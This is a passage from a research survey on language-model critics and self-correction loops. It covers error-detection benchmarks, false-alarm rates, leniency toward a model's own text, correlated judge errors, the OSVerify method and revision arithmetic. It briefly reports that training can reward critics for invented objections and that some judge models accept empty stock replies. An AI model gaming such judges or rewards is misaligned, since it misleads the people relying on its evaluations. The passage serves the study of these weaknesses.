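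Language models also judged whether each review had found each planted error. One researcher independently repeated 132 of these judgments for a single paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had counted the error as found but the researcher did not, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

### What a count of catches hides

A critic could catch every error by objecting to everything, and Litvak's counts of findings show how far real systems go in that direction. GPT-5.5 raised 192 more findings without reasoning than with high reasoning, but caught five fewer errors. Litvak did not check whether the extra findings were correct. Some may have been, because the original papers had flaws of their own.

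MathErrataBench has the same limitation. The K2 Team imposed no penalty for extra reports because its list of known issues is incomplete. The other models reported between 2 and 7 issues per paper, while GPT-6 Astra reported about 15, or roughly 3,000 in total. Astra's reports covered 555 known issues, so if each report concerned one issue, about four in five matched nothing on the list. The unmatched reports could be real errors that the authors never corrected, duplicates or false alarms. Astra's lead in catches is large, but it's unclear from the scores how much of it comes from reporting more issues.

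Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms by running every system on the unaltered papers. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of a critic's objections that are clearly false, which differs from the false-alarm rate used for proofs. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and 2.8% of them were clearly false. Most other systems also stayed below 10%. Some of the remaining objections were ambiguous, so they can't all be counted as correct. The model judges also agreed much less about whether a general objection was false (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58) than about whether a review had found a planted error (0.90 to 0.93).

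Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Of the mathematical objections that the frontier systems raised, 30% were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. The team used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge these objections, which might favor Skepthical. Still, the difference is large enough to matter for a loop that revises proofs, because the reviser would act on the type of objection most likely to be wrong.

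Measuring false alarms as well as catches can change which design looks best. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the planted errors with a 471-word prompt, but 17.1% of its objections to the unaltered papers were false. With the 6,000-word instructions, it found 61.3% of the errors, and only 3.4% of its objections were false.

### Legal citations

Legal documents depend on citations much as proofs depend on earlier lemmas. A lawyer states a rule and cites the page of a court decision that supports it. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models a paragraph and the cited material and asked whether the citation supports the claim. Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs and corrupted some of them. The easy cases cite an unrelated decision, while the hard ones cite the right decision but the wrong page, so the text is usually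 on the right subject but does not support the claim.

All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the easy errors. They caught 37% to 61% of the hard errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. The false-alarm rate is the share of valid citations that the model rejected.

| Model | Opinions: hard errors caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: hard errors caught | Briefs: false alarms |
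|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

No model combined a high catch rate on hard errors with few false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest on briefs, but with a false-alarm rate of 11.9%, most of its objections would be wrong when errors are rare. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and two point to the wrong page. On average, Gemini would catch 1.7 of the two and reject 4.5 of the 38 valid ones, so about 27% of its objections would be right. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch only 1.1 and reject 2.1 valid citations, so about a third of its objections would be right.

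Verma examined the hard errors that GPT-5 had missed and found that about two-thirds of its explanations attributed text to the cited page that the page did not contain. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that a page explicitly stated the legal rule in question, but the page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. Many of the claims contained a word-for-word quotation. In 92% of the misses involving such a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary text search would have exposed the error.

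A stricter prompt told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a citation merely because the topic matched. On court opinions, it raised GPT-4.1's catch rate on hard errors from 38.4% to 66.2%, but also its false-alarm rate from 11.2% to 22.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the catch rate rose by 15 points and the false-alarm rate by only one point. Some answers counted as misses may be correct, because a changed page can support the claim by chance. In a small check, legal analysts agreed with the expected labels 84% to 88% of the time.

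### Planted and natural errors

When researchers plant errors, they know exactly what they changed, so they can calculate the share found, compare types of error and use the original text to look for false alarms. This is harder with natural errors, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper.

An error planted in a finished paper often leaves clues that a natural mistake would not. In one astrophysics paper, the planted error changed the number of dwarf galaxies in the abstract from 14 to 140, but the body and a table still had 14. A critic could find the error by comparing two passages, without understanding any astrophysics. An author who misunderstands a lemma will usually build the rest of the argument on that misunderstanding, so the paper may be wrong but consistent. Tests that use planted contradictions probably overstate how well critics find errors of this second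 kind.

The models found nearly all the planted errors in Litvak's first set, so he revised it until they missed more. The 71% for GPT-5.5 therefore partly reflects how hard he chose to make the test. He also sampled evenly across his categories of error, and nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. If the omissions that every system missed are common, these systems will do worse in practice than on his test.

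Errors that authors corrected themselves are more realistic than planted ones, but the collection can include only errors that somebody noticed, and unnoticed errors may be harder to find. As with the FirstProof problems, models may also have seen a corrected version during training. GPT-5.6 Sol found 54.1% of the natural errors in MathErrataBench, while the older GPT-5.5, with detailed instructions, found 61.3% and 81.1% of the planted errors in the two fields that Zubeldia and colleagues tested. These results are consistent with natural errors being harder to find, but the subjects, prompts and scoring also differed.

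### Reports from use on published work

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. Checking a critic's objections in this way shows what share of them are right, but not what share of the papers' errors the critic missed.

Mathematicians have begun to run similar checks. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, describes a search that Gehrunger and colleagues ran for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. They used GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from recent preprints and look for explicit counterexamples. The model reported a major error, meaning that a central claim needs reworking, in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026. Another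 30% had an error with a simple repair, and 28% had a statement that was literally false but whose intent was clear. Of 137 papers from August and September 2026, 1.5% had a major error.

Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already used AI to check their drafts and fixed what it found. He also says that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may find it harder to spot errors in AI-generated arguments. The lower rate could therefore mean that the papers had improved or that the critic was missing more errors, and the counts can't distinguish the two. The percentages correspond to only 39 papers in the earlier group and two in the later one, where the earlier rate would have produced about eight. Gehrunger reports that each counterexample was verified, but not by whom or what. A search for counterexamples also can't find a faulty proof of a true theorem.

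In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of research. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. One was in a paper of his own from 2023, where a proof misdescribes certain transformations, although the theorem still seems to hold. In other cases, the AI found counterexamples to published theorems.

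Five out of five is encouraging, but a critic whose objections are right only 55% of the time would still get that result about once in 20 tries. The papers also weren't a random sample. Castillo-Ramirez had long wondered about the calculation in his own paper, and his co-author had pointed out the same mistake months earlier. He values the AI mainly because he can verify a specific objection in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found nothing.

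## Why do critics miss errors or report false ones, and what helps?

Detection rates differ greatly between benchmarks, but some causes of missed errors and false alarms recur, and a loop's designer can act on several of them. One of the first causes researchers measured is that a model corrects fewer mistakes in its own text than in the same text from someone else.

### Leniency towards a model's own text

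*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In one example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model must continue a reply that already contains the words "The answer is 3". In the other version, the user's message contains the wrong answer. The model passes if its final answer is right. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school-level word problems with an error planted in the reasoning, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that an earlier model made.

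Tsui defined a model's blind spot as the share of its error-correcting ability that it loses when the error is in its own reply. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages and 20% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Across 14 open models that answer without first reasoning at length, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows how often these models reached the right answer.

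| Where the error is | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own reply, with "Wait" added after the error | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding the word "Wait" removed most of the blind spot, so the models could usually correct the error but did not start looking for one. Tsui traced this to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, only 5% to 10% contain a word such as "Wait" or "However" that signals a change of mind. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

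The reasoning models in the same study had little or no blind spot, and most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure applies to an earlier generation. It also applies to a model continuing its own reply, whereas a loop that sends the draft to a critic in a separate call already presents the draft as outside text.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how the label on a piece of text affects whether a model rejects a false claim in it. Chat models receive text in labeled slots, which distinguish a user's message from a tool's output or the model's own thoughts. The researchers put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among the model's thoughts and asked it to audit its work. They then repeated the test with the identical claim in a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. With the most effective label, the models explicitly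 rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when it appeared among their own thoughts, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. For the two reasoning models in the study, only one of eight comparisons was statistically significant, although each involved just 30 trials.

Part of the gain comes from the copy, because it points to the claim that needs checking. When Chen and colleagues separated the effects of the marked-off copy and the outside label for one model, they found that both contributed. Relabeling did not make final answers more accurate, because the models often worked out the right value anyway, without retracting the false claim. That is harmless when only the answer counts, but it leaves a false step in a proof.

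One possible remedy is to review the work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that this helped, but its author, Song, found weaker evidence when reanalyzing the data in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). The data come from 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with five planted errors each. Song excluded one run because its records might not have been genuine model output. In the remaining data, reviews in a new conversation had an F1 score of 28.6%, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that are correct. Reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

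A model that reviews its own work in a new conversation still has the same habits of reasoning. *QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs for open problems, first used one model as generator and critic in separate calls, and the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. Lu and colleagues tested 21 models and found that those better at solving problems accepted wrong answers more often when the answers came from themselves or their own family of models, and slightly less often when they came from other families. Critics also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the generator's.

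Leniency may be only part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases that suggest self-checking, such as "let me check", and found them in 96% of those from the Qwen3 models, 73% from the DeepSeek models, and only 1% to 2% from two older families. If a model has already checked its work, the remaining errors are mostly ones it can't detect, so a second check will add little.

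Tests on proofs give only weak evidence that models are more lenient with their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors when reviewing Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may simply be harder to spot. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's model accepted its own wrong proofs 33 percentage points more often than it accepted Gemini's, while Gemini accepted its own 10 points less often than it accepted o3's. Neither difference was statistically significant.

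The generator's strength affects how reliable a critic is, whichever model does the reviewing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers used in training. In one study, a critic with no reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Upgrading the generator can therefore make an unchanged critic less reliable, so the critic's error rates need measuring again after every upgrade.

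### Errors that critics share

Adding critics helps only if they miss different errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority verdict of 100 people.

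The models tended to be wrong about the same pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of fully independent judges who would supply as much information. If two judges always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and the pair is worth one vote. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair is worth two. For *k* judges with an average correlation of φ, the number is

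$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Two judges whose votes have a correlation of 0.391 count as about 1.4 independent votes, and five count as about 2. Adding more judges cannot raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine models were therefore wrong 9.1% of the time even when they all agreed, whereas Kohli calculated that nine independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. Giving more weight to the better judges hardly helped. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which left 1.9 effective votes.

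The same arithmetic applies to critics that look for errors. Take two critics that each miss 30% of flawed drafts. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% of the drafts. With a correlation of 0.391, both will miss

$$0.3^2 + 0.391 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \approx 17\%$$

The second critic still catches many errors that the first one misses, but nearly twice as many get past both as independence would suggest.

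Kohli's figures come from judgments about everyday sentences, and people often disagree about such judgments. A second test, in which the models chose the better of two responses, gave a similar correlation of 0.44. Nobody has shown that the correlation is the same for proofs, where errors are less a matter of opinion.

Using critics from different model families barely reduced the correlation between their errors in Kohli's test. Pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.389, compared with about 0.436 for pairs from the same family, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that critics from other families help most, but they measured how a critic treats one generator's answers, while Kohli measured whether judges fail on the same items. A critic from another family can be less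 lenient towards the generator and still have much the same weaknesses as other critics.

Song's experiment gives some support for using at least one outside critic. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the programs and texts. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one fresh Claude review plus one from a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, scored no higher than Claude did on its own work.

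In that experiment, Song counted an error as found if either review reported it. If critics vote instead, a majority that missed a real error can overrule the one critic that found it. Pooling all the critics' objections avoids this, and it let the models in Litvak's study catch more errors together than any of them did alone. But pooling also collects every critic's false objections.

### Invented errors

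OpenAI encountered false objections when it trained CriticGPT, its model for finding bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of those programs. Each critique consisted of comments attached to quoted code. One critique might describe a serious bug correctly but add a false claim, while another might contain only two minor quibbles, so an overall ranking doesn't show what is wrong with each. The contractors therefore also recorded whether a critique included an invented bug or a nitpick.

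Longer critiques were more likely to contain both. This reflects the trade-off mentioned earlier, in which a more aggressive search found more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Asking the same critic to look again can also add false objections. In an earlier experiment, Song found that a second round of review in the same conversation produced 62% more of them without finding more of the planted errors.

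Models also differ in which mistake they tend to make. Gupta and Joshi found that language models used as checkers usually lean towards accepting. On one set of mathematics problems, such a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers on a different test but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Some judges are also easy to fool. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of wrong replies that were only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. A prompt to be stricter may help a lenient critic but could make an already strict one useless.

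### Checking each objection separately

Changing a prompt or a voting threshold mostly trades missed errors for false alarms, or the reverse. Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify, published in October 2026, to reduce missed errors without adding false alarms. It uses a proposer to search the whole solution for errors and a separate validator to answer the narrower question of whether a specific accusation is correct.

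The proposer first reads the whole solution, then splits it at a sensible boundary into two consecutive parts. It splits each part again unless the part is already too small to divide. In the main tests it stopped after two levels of splitting, so it examined up to seven passages: the whole solution, two halves and four quarters. For each passage, the proposer receives the problem and the complete solution but concentrates on that passage. It lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution. OSVerify merges identical objections and keeps the rest.

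Because the proposer is meant to miss as few errors as possible, many of its objections will be wrong. The validator checks them one at a time, again with the whole solution in view. It labels an objection "not real" if the error doesn't exist, "minor" if the error exists but leaves the solution valid, and "substantial" if the error invalidates the solution. The validator judges each objection 16 times, and the objection's score is the share of "substantial" labels.

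The solution's rejection score is the highest score of any objection, since a single fatal error makes a proof wrong. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose the proposer raises three objections to the flawed divisibility draft: that there are 34 multiples of 3, that there are 16 multiples of 6, not 17, and that step 4 doesn't explain the subtraction. The validator might call the first substantial in 1 of 16 tries, the second in 15 and the third in 3. The solution's score would then be 15/16, and it would be rejected at a threshold of one-half. If the draft had the correct count of 16, the second objection would disappear, the score would fall to 3/16 and OSVerify would accept the draft despite the other two objections. The critique sent to a reviser could also omit the false claim about multiples of 3, which led to a harmful edit in the earlier example.

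This rule requires a very accurate validator, especially when the proposer is thorough and raises many objections. If the proposer raises 20 false or minor objections to a sound proof, and the validator has an independent 2% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the system will reject the proof 33% of the time.

To test whether specific accusations are easier to judge, Nie and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen sound one. If two flawed proofs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound proofs score 0.5 and 0.1, the flawed proof scores higher in three of the four pairs of one flawed and one sound proof, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

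On research-level proofs from the FirstProof problems, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors. The second figure measures only the validator's performance, so it doesn't account for errors that the proposer never raises.

AUROC also averages over every threshold, including ones that would reject half of all sound proofs. Nie and colleagues therefore compared the methods at a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and the table gives their results as miss rates. In the voting method, the model judges the whole proof 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative.

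| Model and method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | FirstProof research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-mini, voting | 41.9% | 17.1% | 57.4% |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 17.1% | 14.3% | 40.0% |

OSVerify missed fewer flawed proofs than voting in every comparison. It uses many more calls to the model, but that doesn't explain the advantage, because with gpt-oss-120b on the FirstProof proofs it also did better when both methods could process the same amount of text. Voting stopped improving after a certain number of calls because more votes only measure the same flawed judgment more precisely.

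The miss rates in the table would probably be higher on new proofs, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same proofs they tested on. On a new collection, the same threshold might also produce more than 5% false alarms. The results also vary between runs. For gpt-oss-120b on the Putnam proofs, the standard deviation of OSVerify's miss rate was 14 percentage points.

Even at these rates, OSVerify can't certify a research proof on its own, but it can reduce how many proofs an expert must read. At the FirstProof rates, if 5% of submitted proofs are sound, an expert using gpt-oss-120b with voting would read about 13.8 accepted proofs for every sound one. OSVerify lowers that to 9.4, and the trained validator lowers it to 8.5.

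Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found errors in all of them, which experts confirmed. The main results still held after repairs. In another case, several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reviewed a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, for 12 rounds without finding an error. According to Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, the system found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the procedure can matter more than the strength of the model. But it is a single case that the developers selected, and they don't report how many false objections experts had to dismiss.

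### Training critics on the quality of their objections

Training can encourage a critic to invent errors. If it is rewarded only for a correct verdict, a critic that rejects a flawed proof because of an imaginary gap gets the same reward as one that finds the real mistake. Kong and colleagues removed part of this incentive by also rewarding good explanations.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) describes a larger training program in which one model learns both to write proofs and to find faults in them. An added step, called meta-verification, checks the critique itself, so an unfounded objection counts against the critic even when its verdict is right. The developers report that this greatly reduced the number of invented issues.

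The developers also rewarded the generator for finding and fixing problems in its own proof before submitting it. Training alternated between the two skills. A better critic gave the generator more accurate feedback, and the improved generator produced proofs whose errors were harder to find. To keep the critic improving, they ran many automatic checks on these difficult proofs and used the results as new training labels instead of human grades.

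Automatic labels save expert time, but if every check misses the same error, the critic learns to accept the flawed proof. Agreement among many checks by similar models is weak protection against this, given the correlations that Kohli found.

OSVerify trains its validator on similar labels but uses reference solutions to make them more reliable. For a sound proof, Nie and colleagues marked every objection as harmless. For a flawed proof, they gave an untrained validator the correct answer and asked it to judge each objection five times. They marked the objection as substantial if at least three judgments upheld it and discarded it otherwise. Training on these labels cut the miss rate on the Putnam proofs from 29.6% to 10.4% but didn't help on the Hard2Verify proofs. The validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors the proposer raised in Hard2Verify, so only a better proposer could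 have reduced the misses further.

### Which role needs the strongest model?

The designer of a loop may have money for only one large model. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, tested whether a large model helps most in drafting, critique or revision. They ran one round of all three steps on five tasks, varying the size of the model in one role while keeping the largest model in the other two. The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the Gemma 3 models from 1 billion to 27 billion.

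The table shows the difference between the best and worst final scores as the size of the model in each role varied. The figures are in percentage points, except in the last row, which uses GPT-4 ratings.

| Task | Qwen3: generator | Critic | Reviser | Gemma 3: generator | Critic | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Summarizing news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
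| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Completing stories | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

With Qwen3, the size of the reviser mattered most on all five tasks. With Gemma 3, the size of the generator mattered more on three of them. The size of the critic mattered least on every task for both families.

Even the smallest Qwen3 critic still helped, raising scores by about 4 to 11 points on average compared with asking the reviser to improve the draft without a critique. Its feedback was also closer in quality to the largest critic's than their difference in size suggests. When Yang and colleagues graded samples of critiques by hand, 64% of the small critic's comments on logic puzzles were free of misleading advice, compared with 70% of the largest critic's. In one meeting plan, both critics flagged a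 75-minute meeting that had been given only 60 minutes, but only the large one flagged another meeting that began before the person was available. The reviser often failed to use such extra findings.

A weak reviser could make a draft worse. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size, revisions scored lower on average than first drafts. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made a draft worse. In 41 of them, the critique contained no misleading advice, but the reviser altered correct parts of the draft while trying to follow it. In the other nine, it followed bad advice. The largest reviser, given the same drafts and critiques, generally kept the correct parts and ignored the bad advice. This comparison overstates the largest reviser's advantage, because the researchers chose only cases in which it had done better.

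These results support spending on a better reviser before a better critic when errors are fairly easy to see, as they are in a timetable. They don't show that a small critic is enough for difficult proofs, where the small models that Naik and colleagues tested missed many more errors than the frontier models did. The critic in this experiment also couldn't accept or reject a draft, since the reviser always acted and the round then ended. When a critic decides whether a proof is finished, even a capable reviser has no chance to fix the errors in a proof the critic wrongly accepts.

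## When does another round of revision raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

A round of revision corrects some wrong drafts and introduces errors into some that were right. Whether accuracy rises depends on how often each happens and on how many drafts were right to begin with. If most drafts are already right, revision is more likely to lower accuracy, because it has few errors to correct and could introduce errors into many sound arguments.

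### The arithmetic of a round

Let *A* be the accuracy before the round, meaning the share of drafts that are right. The repair rate *r* is the share of wrong drafts that the round makes right, and the regression rate *g* is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. Accuracy after the round is

$$A' = A(1-g) + (1-A)\,r$$

The first term counts the right drafts that stay right, and the second counts the wrong drafts that become right. Accuracy rises only if repairs, (1 − *A*)*r*, outnumber regressions, *Ag*, which means

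$$\frac{r}{g} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

Suppose a round of revision repairs 30% of wrong drafts (*r* = 0.30) and spoils 5% of right ones (*g* = 0.05). If 50 of 100 drafts start out right, the round repairs 15 and spoils 2.5 on average, so accuracy rises from 50% to 62.5%. If 90 start out right, it repairs 3 and spoils 4.5 on average, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use this inequality to decide whether to run another round. The rule gets stricter as drafts improve. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the repair rate must be more than 3 times the regression rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a reviser that spoils more than one in 19 right drafts lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

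If the rates stay constant, repeated rounds move accuracy towards the level at which repairs and regressions cancel. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the path it takes from a starting accuracy *A*₀:

$$A_t = L - (1-r-g)^t\,(L - A_0), \qquad L = \frac{r}{r+g}$$

In the example, accuracy approaches a limit *L* of 85.7%, and each round closes 35% of the remaining gap. If accuracy starts at 50%, it rises to 62.5%, 70.6%, 75.9%, 79.3% and 81.6% over five rounds. If it starts at 90%, it falls gradually towards 85.7%.

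With constant rates like these, accuracy can't rise for a few rounds and then fall. If it starts below the limit, each round raises it a little less than the one before, and the only reason to stop is the cost of running more rounds. It's best not to revise at all if accuracy starts above the limit, because each round would lower it. The limit is 100% for a reviser that never spoils a correct draft and can repair every kind of error.

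### Measured repair and regression rates

The same team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), had already measured the two rates separately in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, dividing self-correction into keeping right answers (1 − *g*) and correcting wrong ones (*r*). They gave the models no critique and asked each question again. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with the ratios calculated from their figures.

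| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repair rate | Regression rate | Ratio *r*/*g* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 48.1% | 2.7% | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 14.6 |

Llama3-8B changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones than GPT-4 Turbo did, yet its accuracy rose seven points while GPT-4 Turbo's fell 1.5. GPT-4 Turbo had few wrong answers to correct, and it corrected a smaller share of them than Llama3-8B did.

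Changing the prompt moves both rates in the same direction. On average over three benchmarks, a prompt that urged Llama3-8B to look for errors raised its repair rate from 29.3% to 48.7%, but also raised its regression rate from 9.1% to 32.2%. A prompt that encouraged confidence in the first answer instead lowered the rates to 14.6% and 3.8%. By the formula, these averages mean that the fault-finding prompt raises accuracy only when fewer than about 60% of the drafts are right, and the confidence prompt only when fewer than about 79% are. Yang, Zhang and colleagues improved both rates only by training the model on examples in which it had to keep a right answer or correct a wrong one.

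Liu and Meng measured the rates for seven models on three datasets and found that revision lowered accuracy unless the regression rate was below about 0.5%. The threshold is probably that low because the models were already accurate. At 95% accuracy and a repair rate of 10%, for example, the inequality gives a break-even regression rate of 0.53%. On harder problems, where initial accuracy is lower, a loop could tolerate a much higher regression rate.

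Liu and Meng's experiment with GPT-4o-mini shows how much a low regression rate matters. Prompting the model to verify its answer before changing it cut the rate from 2% to zero and turned a 6.2-point loss in accuracy into a 0.2-point gain. A 2% regression rate can lower accuracy by at most two points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds. But preventing regressions did little more than stop the decline. A substantial gain also requires correcting wrong answers, which Liu and Meng suspect depends more on training than on prompts.

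Some papers report these changes as shares of all answers, which makes them hard to compare with *r* and *g*. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) defines its "wrong-to-correct" and "correct-to-wrong" rates this way. In the example with 90% accuracy, a repair rate of 30% and a regression rate of 5% would be reported as 3% and 4.5%. Comparing the two shares shows directly whether the round helped, but neither can be applied to a set of drafts with a different accuracy.

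### The dispute over self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models became less accurate on reasoning problems when they reviewed their own answers, whereas *Self-Refine* had suggested six months earlier that a model could improve its work by criticizing it. In the later paper, models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again, without outside help. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. Different review prompts changed the size of the losses but did not produce gains.

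Accuracy rose when Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 97.5%, and GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 84.3%. Accuracy could not fall under this procedure, because the model never had a chance to change a right answer. The procedure requires the answers in advance, so it measures what revision could achieve with a perfect critic.

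Huang and colleagues did not publish how many of GPT-4's GSM8K answers changed in each direction. Reitich calculated that the first round must have repaired between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. If the rates were the same in both rounds, the three published accuracies imply a repair rate of about 32% and a regression rate of about 6%. The first round would then have had about 3 repairs and 11 regressions, and accuracy would eventually settle near 85%. Two unknown rates can always fit two changes in accuracy, so this doesn't confirm that the rates were constant. But GPT-4 could have repaired nearly a third of its wrong answers each round and still lost 6.5 points over two rounds.

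Huang and colleagues also argued that a poor first prompt can make revision look better than it is. In one task from *Self-Refine*, the model had to write text using a given list of concepts. Madaan and colleagues had reported that revision raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. With the same prompts, Huang and colleagues found a rise from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then put all the requirements in the first prompt, including some that had appeared only in the feedback prompt. The first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

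When several copies of a model debated their answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy reached 83.0% after nine responses. A majority vote among nine independent answers, with no debate, reached 88.2%. A loop therefore has to beat other methods that use the same number of model calls, as well as its own first draft.

The two sides disagree less about mathematics than their papers' titles suggest. Madaan and colleagues also found almost no gain in mathematics, and their large improvements came from other tasks. Similarly, Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier study in their survey in which a model successfully corrected its own answers on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training, and on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers divide into parts that the model can check separately.

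Some apparent repairs don't involve reasoning. A grading program marks an answer wrong if it can't read the format, so a revision that restates the same answer in a readable format counts as a repair. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these format repairs from changes in content for models with 0.8 billion to 12 billion parameters, and warns that format repairs can be mistaken for changes in content.

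### What reasoning models changed

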